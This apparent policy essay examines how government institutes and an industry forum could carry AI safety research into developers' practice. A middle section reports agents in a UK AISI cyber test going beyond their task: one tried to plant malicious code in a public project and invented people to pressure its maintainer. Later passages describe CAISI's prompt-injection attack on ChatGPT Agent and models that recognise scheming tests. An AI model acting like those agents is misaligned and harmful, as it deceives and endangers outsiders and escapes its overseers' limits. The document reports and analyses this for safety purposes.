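On 12 October 2026, UK AISI began a programme that could become its most direct route into developers' practice. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, especially because some risks now emerge during a model's development. The institute wants to work with developers on the practices they need most urgently.

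UK AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and isn't trying to impose requirements. This fits its director's 2025 remark, reported by Hersey, that nobody should expect mature standards for today's uses of AI while developers are looking ahead to much more disruptive technology. UK AISI can revise informal guidance far more quickly than a standards body can revise a standard.

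UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, covers monitorability, which is how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers don't yet understand their limits well. Some of the most useful ones could also become less effective as AI develops. A developer that wants better monitors therefore needs evidence about which techniques work on its own agents, and AISI's attacks on companies' monitors are a good source of that evidence.

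This programme is mostly handover, and it also involves learning what developers need. It resembles the academy's guidance to American allergists on omalizumab, except that a regulator had already reviewed the drug's trials when the academy wrote that guidance. UK AISI will often have to recommend practices for which nobody has comparable evidence, or produce the evidence itself.

The programme is less than two months old, so it is too early to look for adoption. It is also unclear whether developers have adopted UK AISI's earlier guidance. In 2025 the institute published principles for evaluating safeguards and an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The Frontier Model Forum's vague remark about how developers document their safeguards may refer partly to this kind of work. UK AISI could avoid the same uncertainty about the new programme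 by asking participating developers to publish which practices they have adopted, and when.

### Agents that acted against real people

In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. The agents' task was to find protected information in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most they could do.

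In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that human vigilance had sometimes prevented harm, and only narrowly.

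The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. That rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. It is also unclear when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

UK AISI's own choices contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. The institute hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it didn't monitor the tests as they ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It shut down all the runs within an hour. It told GitHub, where much of the activity had taken place, and planned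 an independent review by METR.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The incident matters for carrying research into practice because developers give UK AISI models with fewer protections than anyone else gets, and rely on it to contain them. A company that reads the report might reasonably hesitate to also share the means to retrain a model. However, the incident isn't strong evidence that UK AISI is less careful than other organisations, because Anthropic's models had also reached real systems during tests. UK AISI found the problem itself and published an unusually frank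 account of its mistakes.

The interruption of about nine weeks would set back an intermediary whose clients replace their models so often. But most validation of safety methods doesn't require an agent with open internet access, and the institute's other work continued. On 28 September it published an evaluation that simulates this type of attack on outside software. GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had a test within two months for a behaviour that had taken it by surprise. Developers could use similar tests to check whether a training method reduces the behaviour.

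### The White House request

In September 2026, UK AISI learned that its access also depends on the US government. Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official said that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model".

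The US then changed course. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give UK AISI their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have lasted longer, since the three models came out two days before the first report.

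Outsiders sometimes get only a few days to test an unreleased model, so a 17-day interruption can remove UK AISI from a release entirely.

It would do less damage to translating research into practice. An intermediary testing a probe needs deep access for months, but it can do most of that work on a model that is already released. UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra appeared while the request was in force, weeks after OpenAI released the model. The greater danger is that a developer would hesitate to start a long project with a foreign government body if its own government might object halfway through.

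New British powers wouldn't remove this danger. Parliament could perhaps make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company facing conflicting demands from two governments might delay its UK launch. UK AISI would be safer if it had an agreement with the US that covered long research projects as well as early testing. The two governments' 2024 agreement to share access to models evidently didn't prevent the request.

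### Should UK AISI rely less on early access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity in November 2026, conclude that UK AISI can no longer take early access for granted and would like it to do more work that doesn't depend on it. They propose, among other things, that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. UK AISI would develop Inspect into a common standard and help define what firms must be able to do before they check AI in critical infrastructure. The UK's national accreditation body could then certify firms that qualify.

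They also want the institute to lead research on neglected topics, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think it could be an honest broker, because it has strong technical staff and belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. They worry most that the institute will overstretch those staff, so they advise it against becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services.

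The institute needs something to offer when a government or company stops cooperating with it. Inspect was a good investment partly because nobody can withdraw it. If the institute did less testing of models before release, it would also free up people who know both these models and the companies' safety teams. They would be well suited to helping developers put safety research into practice.

But the assurance proposal would take the institute in another direction, because many customers of assurance firms will be banks, hospitals and public bodies. Better assurance might help them a lot, but it wouldn't get OpenAI to adopt a training method. If the government wants UK AISI to do translation, the institute should give up some early access only where it gets longer and deeper access to released models in exchange.

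The advice about funding also needs qualifying, because UK AISI already funds research. Running a large grant programme takes time from technical staff, who have to choose projects and follow their progress. But grants buy work from people who would never join the civil service, and the institute's contacts inside developers could make it a better funder than a charity without them. The 60 funded projects also give it an early look at methods that developers haven't tried. A second round of grants would help developers less than a team of six or seven engineers who test the best results of the first round with a company that has agreed in advance to consider using them.

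## Could the US government or other national institutes do it?

The US government is better placed than the British government to get access to frontier models, because most of the companies that train them are American. CAISI, its testing centre, has agreements with five of them. Unlike UK AISI, the US government can also force a company to withdraw a model, and it did so in June 2026. That power may persuade developers to adopt safety methods, but it may also make them reluctant to show the government unfinished work.

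### Three names for one centre

CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to new models before and after release, and work on ways to reduce the risks it found, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The institute also planned to join UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. As written, this arrangement was quite close to the job of an intermediary.

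In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name left out "safety", but FedScoop reported that the main role stayed more or less the same. At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. As a result, CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

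NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current mandate. The centre is industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors, and works on guidelines for measuring and improving security.

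Carrying outside research into developers' practice could fit under joint research or the security guidelines. A filter for questions about weapons is an obvious candidate, but training that makes a model less likely to scheme is harder to justify under a mandate that stresses demonstrable risks, because researchers mostly see scheming in test scenarios.

The mandate could also change again quickly. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that CAISI lacks both statutory backing and the resources it needs. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) published the text of a bill that would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Until Congress passes such a bill, a commerce secretary can redirect CAISI much as Lutnick did, perhaps halfway through a joint project.

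### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before public release and continue to assess them afterwards. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models.

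Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI could use these to do part of the validation that *Deep Ignorance* couldn't do on a frontier model. A full test would also involve retraining the model, and NIST's announcement doesn't mention that kind of access.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Experts from across the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. No university or nonprofit could easily match this. Testers with classified information about real weapons programmes could find out whether a filter blocks the questions that matter most.

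However, classified results are hard to share. A developer's engineers might not have clearance to see which questions got through, and the university group that invented the filter might never learn why it failed. CAISI would have to build an unclassified test that exposes the same weakness, which takes time and isn't always possible.

The 2026 agreements provide for joint research to improve model assessment and advance AI security, and NIST expects them to encourage voluntary product improvements. It is unclear whether any of this has led a developer to adopt an outside method. When NIST described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025, it referred readers to the companies' own posts for the concrete improvements, which were mainly repairs to existing safeguards and products.

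CAISI's publications are mostly about measurement. NIST lists assessments of Chinese models, a guide to the statistics of evaluations, and a draft on measuring uplift, or how much AI improves someone's ability to carry out a task. The centre has also published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, which are closer to developers' daily work. It also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data without exposing it. If such software worked on frontier models, outside researchers could test a method without the developer handing over the model.

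CAISI's budget in 2024 was a small fraction of UK AISI's. Even if the budget has grown since, CAISI probably has few engineers who could spend six months on one method, because it also evaluates the models of five developers.

### A flaw in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented change a developer made because of CAISI's work is a security fix. In July 2025, OpenAI and CAISI began looking for flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version.

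It found two new flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Accounts differ on who thought so. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this view to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's first-hand account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), attributes it to CAISI's team.

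The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and the attack got past the protections about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The team included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents. A team with only one kind of specialist might well have stopped at the first conclusion. An intermediary that validates safety methods would need a similar mix, because a method can look sound to a machine learning researcher and still fail when someone attacks the software around it.

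Getting a company to repair a flaw is much easier than getting it to adopt a training method. OpenAI had a working attack as proof that the problem was real, and its engineers could check their repair by running the attack again. The repair wouldn't take away anything customers wanted. Software companies also have long experience with reports of flaws, so they usually have staff whose job is to respond.

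A training method such as inoculation prompting is meant to make a model misbehave less often, which might not be visible in any one conversation. The developer can't confirm this benefit by repeating an attack, and when the evidence is mixed, the developer can reasonably wait for more.

A serious finding can make a developer willing to consider more than a patch, as when Anthropic restructured its safeguards. CAISI could keep track of outside research on each type of weakness it tests for. When it reported a flaw, it could then name a method or two that might prevent that whole class of flaws, and offer to help test them. This would need far fewer staff than if CAISI built every method itself.

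### Has voluntary testing become licensing?

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. The order expressly rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing.

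Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. They returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. *Axios* reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared an open launch. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

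*The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication *Lawfare* (Conner, 2026), calls the result a de facto licensing system. Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether a developer may still share them with other governments. Conner made the argument at more length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI could technically have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

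Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but a commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The proposed remedy is a law that would let a president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

Others had read the June order as a real limit on the government. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a basis in law. That may be true of a formal scheme, but the government didn't need one in June because it had export controls and a company willing to comply with a request.

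This is awkward for CAISI because it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls. Conner doesn't connect CAISI's tests with the withdrawal, but a developer has to consider the possibility that they are linked. A developer that shows CAISI a half-finished safeguard may be giving the Commerce Department evidence that its model is dangerous. A cautious company would wait until the safeguard was finished, when it would be too late for much of the help an intermediary could offer.

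Secrecy is another problem. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, but NIST's list shows no recent assessments of American models. If a similar restriction applied to safety methods, CAISI might learn that a method worked at OpenAI and be unable to tell Google.

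Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common standard, outside assessors do much of the testing, and the NSA supply classified details about threats. This would make CAISI's knowledge easier to share. But the present arrangement, which Tillipman criticises, also has an advantage for an intermediary. Because the NSA decides which models get the special label, CAISI doesn't have to make that decision about the companies it works with.

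### Would pressure speed up adoption?

There is a good argument for some coercion. A company that adopts a costly safety method may lose ground to rivals that don't. If the government requires the same thing of all of them, none has to go first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that even Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though the article calls the actual intervention arbitrary.

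The GPT-5.6 launch is fairly strong evidence that pressure changes what developers do, since Altman publicly disliked the result. The pressure changed who could use the model at first, but there is no sign that it changed how OpenAI had trained the model.

Government purchasing could have a slower but deeper effect. Tillipman gives the example of a US law that requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large customers began to ask for the same documents. Making one accessible product was cheaper than maintaining separate versions, so the requirement changed the commercial market as well. Security checks for cloud services followed a similar path: they began as government guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and were later written into law.

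CAISI already has a small role in purchasing. In March 2026 it agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform where federal agencies test and adopt AI. If agencies preferred models with a well-validated safeguard, a developer could hope to earn back the cost of adopting it, as Fraunhofer's clients do.

The comparison with accessibility works only if buyers can check what they are getting. A tester can establish whether a blind person can use a website, but it is much harder to establish that a model doesn't scheme, especially if the model often recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra does. A rule that models must pass a scheming test might favour those that are best at recognising the test. If the rule instead required a particular training method, companies might keep using that method after researchers had found a better one.

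Pressure therefore makes most sense for safeguards that outsiders can verify, such as filters for questions about weapons, and only after someone has shown that they work on frontier models. Intermediaries could then have less persuading to do, but careful validation would matter more because a mistaken requirement would affect every developer at once.

### The White House accord

The government's latest attempt relies on promises. At the end of September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls that keep their technology behaving as intended, to resolve problems promptly and to have outsiders check the controls. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". TechSpot found no penalties in it and no requirement to publish the results of the outside checks.

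A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the follow-up. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first official meeting and didn't discuss new laws or rules. It also plans a system through which companies would warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Its leaders told the companies that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

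The original accord was voluntary and had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which are also voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

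The roadmaps are the most promising part for outside research. A company that has to announce controls and dates has a reason to look at methods from elsewhere, and someone inside it becomes responsible for delivering those controls. The lack of such a person is one likely reason outside results stall.

But four weeks is too short to validate a new method, so the first roadmaps will probably consist of things the companies already do or had planned. The companies also write their own minimum standards and could set them at the level of current practice. The director of national intelligence and the national cyber director lead the working group on the accord, not CAISI. CAISI could still give the group a list of controls with evidence on how well each one works, and update the list before the companies revise their roadmaps. If several developers then added an outside method they had previously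 ignored, the argument for pressure would look much stronger.

### What can the other national institutes do?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the UK government announced the new name and became the network's coordinator.

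The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It covers how to choose a test, check that it measures the right thing, draw out a model's full ability and find mistakes in the set-up. For example, it advises evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

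The guide leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These tests would show whether most safety methods work. For example, evaluating a filter requires a safeguard test, and evaluating anti-scheming training requires a propensity test. AISI says network members plan more guidance, with particular attention to what agents can do.

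Even so, the guide could help with the other half of a validation, checking whether a method has made the model worse. It advises evaluators to grade all models the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts to measure each model's best performance. Suppose a developer trains one version of a model with inoculation prompts and another without. If the first version merely responds better to differently worded instructions, a test with fixed wording would make the method look more damaging than it is.

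Only the US and UK institutes have a clear public record of testing unreleased frontier models, and the White House request in September showed that the UK's access can stop at short notice. Membership of the network doesn't include such access. Developers also have little reason to give an unreleased model to ten governments, since each extra copy or login is another chance for a leak.

The network may also struggle to be a neutral source of advice. NIST (2026) announced in February that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network's discussions. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Other members might reasonably wonder whether a recommendation reflects the evidence or the interests of American companies.

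The other eight members can still do useful validation on open-weight models. Japan's institute could test whether the university group's probe works in Japanese, and Kenya's could try it in Swahili, without asking any developer for access. If they wrote the tests in Inspect, developers could easily rerun them.

Such projects could follow the advice France's institute has published for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends first establishing what decision the work will inform and which results would change the next step. For the probe, that would mean asking a developer before the tests begin how many languages it would have to work in, and how rarely it would have to raise false alarms, for the company to install it. CAISI and UK AISI already talk to the developers' safety teams, so they could ask on the other institutes' behalf.

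## Could the Frontier Model Forum do it?

Six developers run the Frontier Model Forum, so it doesn't have to negotiate access to them one at a time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Since March 2025 it has had a channel for these rivals to tell each other about weaknesses in their models. But it doesn't appear to have a laboratory or models of its own, and its main report on safeguards mostly describes what its members already do.

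### A trade association with six members

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) under US tax law, the category for business leagues such as chambers of commerce. Such bodies serve an industry's common interests, whereas a charity has to serve the public. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum doesn't lobby, although its legal form would allow it to. Members' fees pay for its work, and its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

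A board of representatives from the member companies oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* lists six board members, one from each company. At least four work in policy or public affairs, and none has a title that suggests they run model training. They can introduce an outsider to the right colleagues, but they probably can't promise those colleagues' time.

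The founders planned for some outside influence. In their launch announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, they promised to set up, within months, an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. In an earlier version of *Our mission*, the Forum promised a global advisory board. The current version mentions only the members' board, and it is unclear whether the Forum ever set up the advisory board.

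To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The most prominent American developer outside the Forum is Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. Mistral in France and all the Chinese developers are also outside it.

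Ability alone doesn't explain the Chinese companies' absence. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In UK AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, so it would probably qualify on that measure. But in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that foreign rivals were a threat because they could copy American models' abilities by training on those models' answers. Companies that see each other as threats are unlikely to share jailbreaks.

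### Sharing weaknesses and threats

The March 2025 agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page defines the three kinds of information the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and this category includes evidence about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

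Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that disguises requests in code words, and suspects it works on other companies' models. Anthropic can pass it to other members through the Forum's confidential channel, which is meant to connect the teams that build defences. OpenAI could then try the jailbreak on its own model, add it to a classifier's training data, or generate synthetic examples to fix the vulnerability. OpenAI couldn't use the information to improve its product in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security.

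The Forum has published little about how it passes reports to its members. Outsiders don't know whether its staff check a report first, whether every member receives it, or how long the process takes.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for dual-use prompts, such as a question about a virus that either a vaccine researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but didn't name any of the improvements or firms.

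OpenAI and Anthropic gave stronger evidence than this about their work with the government institutes, describing specific weaknesses and repairs. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a repair can help attackers find the same flaw in a model that still has it. But the Forum could safely publish how many reports members exchanged, how many led a recipient to change something, and how long those changes took.

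The agreement also mostly covers problems rather than solutions. A new jailbreak clearly belongs, but the university group's probe isn't a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability. Members seem to exchange some solutions, since the February update mentions safety protocols and safety research is one of the permitted uses. A fourth category for safeguards that a member has tested, including those that failed, would bring the agreement much closer to translation.

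The Forum has an advantage over CAISI here, because a developer can use it to show rivals an unfinished safeguard without showing the department that withdrew Anthropic's models. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, legal liability or losing ground to competitors, and that taking part in an information-sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a duty to report to regulators. It also wants to explore sharing with governments. If it starts doing so, it will have to keep the two channels separate, or members may become more guarded.

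### Reports on what members already do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. Their subjects include biological risk thresholds, security for AI agents, and whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. The most relevant to safety methods is *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report on how developers reduce the most serious risks.

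The report groups the methods by what they do. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to behave well, detect misuse, restrict who can use it, or help others defend themselves. The report explains how the methods in each group work and where they fail. The developer practices it refers to are mainly those of the Forum's members.

Most of the tools it names also come from members. They include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, Google's ShieldGemma filters and several of Meta's tools, such as Llama Guard. The report mostly uses research from elsewhere as links to support general points, and much of that research concerns weaknesses. For example, it links to a 2023 paper in which Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. It doesn't mention circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and others published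 a year before the report.

The report warns that filtering all dual-use material out of training data would badly damage a model's usefulness in science, and that a model might still infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. It calls for research into what filtering can achieve alone. Less than two months later, *Deep Ignorance* reported results on small models that were relevant to all three points. As a more active intermediary, the Forum could have asked its members whether those results held on larger models and published a joint answer. The Forum's list of publications includes no later edition of the report.

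Outside researchers can still learn from the report. According to its section on probes, developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model, and a probe's accuracy depends on whether it averages its scores over a text or takes the highest one. Google's tests on long prompts later showed how much this choice matters. The university group would have known to test both options if it had read the report first.

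Here, knowledge flows from developers to researchers, which is also part of an intermediary's job. But the report describes methods in general terms and doesn't specify which problems members most want outsiders to solve or what false-alarm rate they would accept.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that began in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a lot of AI safety work. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund until the institute began to wind down in 2025, and then the Forum took over.

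The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, or about $330,000 each. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11, or about $470,000 each. Grants of this size are useful to a small research group, but the whole fund is less than half the size of UK AISI's Alignment Project. The Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million altogether, so less than $2 million may be left. It plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

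The Annual Report describes two funded projects, both tests of AI models. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems in virus experiments, many with photographs or microscope images. A model that does well on it could help someone whose experiment keeps failing, in ways that written instructions often can't. Nemesys Insights developed about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help with bacterial weapons. The dataset was still awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

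The Forum doesn't name a member that adopted either test, but there is evidence that members have used the first. Anthropic reported scores on it in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI has tested models on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions. It is unclear how much of this depended on the fund's grant. Still, this is the Forum's best example of outside work reaching its members, and it fits the pattern in which developers adopt outside tests more readily than outside training methods.

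There is no similar public evidence for a safeguard the fund paid for. But the grants mostly went to evaluations, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to whether members would use one. To find out, the Forum could reserve part of a grant for engineering after publication and ask a member to agree beforehand to try the safeguard.

### What SEMATECH had

Rival companies have done much more together than the Forum's members do. Fourteen US chipmakers, including IBM and Intel, formed SEMATECH in 1987 because Japanese companies were making memory chips more cheaply and with fewer defects. It had about $200 million a year, half from the members and half from the US Defense Department. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

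SEMATECH built its own fabrication plant in Austin, Texas, where engineers could test a machine or a manufacturing process under conditions close to those in a real factory. About half of its technical staff were on loan from member companies for up to two and a half years. These loans solved much of the problem of handing results over to members, because the engineers returned to their companies knowing how to use what SEMATECH had developed and able to argue for it.

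SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing processes jointly, but its members didn't want to share their best process knowledge with rivals. It increasingly worked on the machines and materials that all of them bought from outside suppliers. A better machine helped every member without requiring any of them to reveal how it made its chips.

Economists disagree about how much SEMATECH achieved. American chipmakers regained market share in the early 1990s, but exchange rates, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift from memory chips to microprocessors also helped them. In 1996, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year. They thought this might be because the companies were duplicating less work. A safety consortium could bring a similar saving, but the public would benefit only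 if developers spent some of it on other safety work.

The Forum would need far more money to develop methods itself. If each of its six members paid $15 million a year, SEMATECH's old maximum, the Forum would have $90 million a year, 30 times its 2025 revenue, even before adjusting for inflation. It would also need engineers. Two from each member would make a team of 12, about twice the number who did the core research on either Anthropic's 2026 classifiers or Google's probes.

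A test bed would be harder for the Forum to copy. Chipmakers used many of the same machines, so a result from Austin was likely to carry over to their own factories. If the Forum trained its own model, members would doubt results from it, as they doubt results from open-weight models.

A shared experiment on the members' own models would probably work better. The Forum could send each company the probe's code, training instructions and a fixed set of test conversations. Its engineers would train the probe on their own model and report how many false statements it missed and how often it raised false alarms. The Forum would compare the results and tell the university group where the probe had failed. No company would have to share its weights, and the group would learn how the probe performed on six developers' models instead of one. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, so the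 Forum would need some way to check their figures.

SEMATECH's change of plan also suggests that a consortium should start with probes, filters and testing software. These resemble the suppliers' machines, because a developer can use them without revealing how it trains its model. Training methods are more like the manufacturing processes that chipmakers guarded. Not all of them are secret, since Anthropic has published its use of inoculation prompting, but a consortium that began with them would probably lose time negotiating over secrets.

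### What competition law allows

US competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and they usually allow joint research. A 1984 law, which SEMATECH relied on, requires courts to judge joint research ventures this way. It also protects ventures that notify the government from triple damages if they lose a lawsuit.

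Companies can't defend an agreement just by saying that it makes people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price because cheap work could be dangerous. A 1969 case is even closer to the Forum's situation. The Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over their joint programme on pollution controls, alleging that they had used it to avoid competing to develop and install the equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Rivals that study safety methods together could likewise agree, perhaps tacitly, that none of them will adopt an expensive one first.

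The latest case, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, concerns a different kind of cooperation. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and asked to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

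The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

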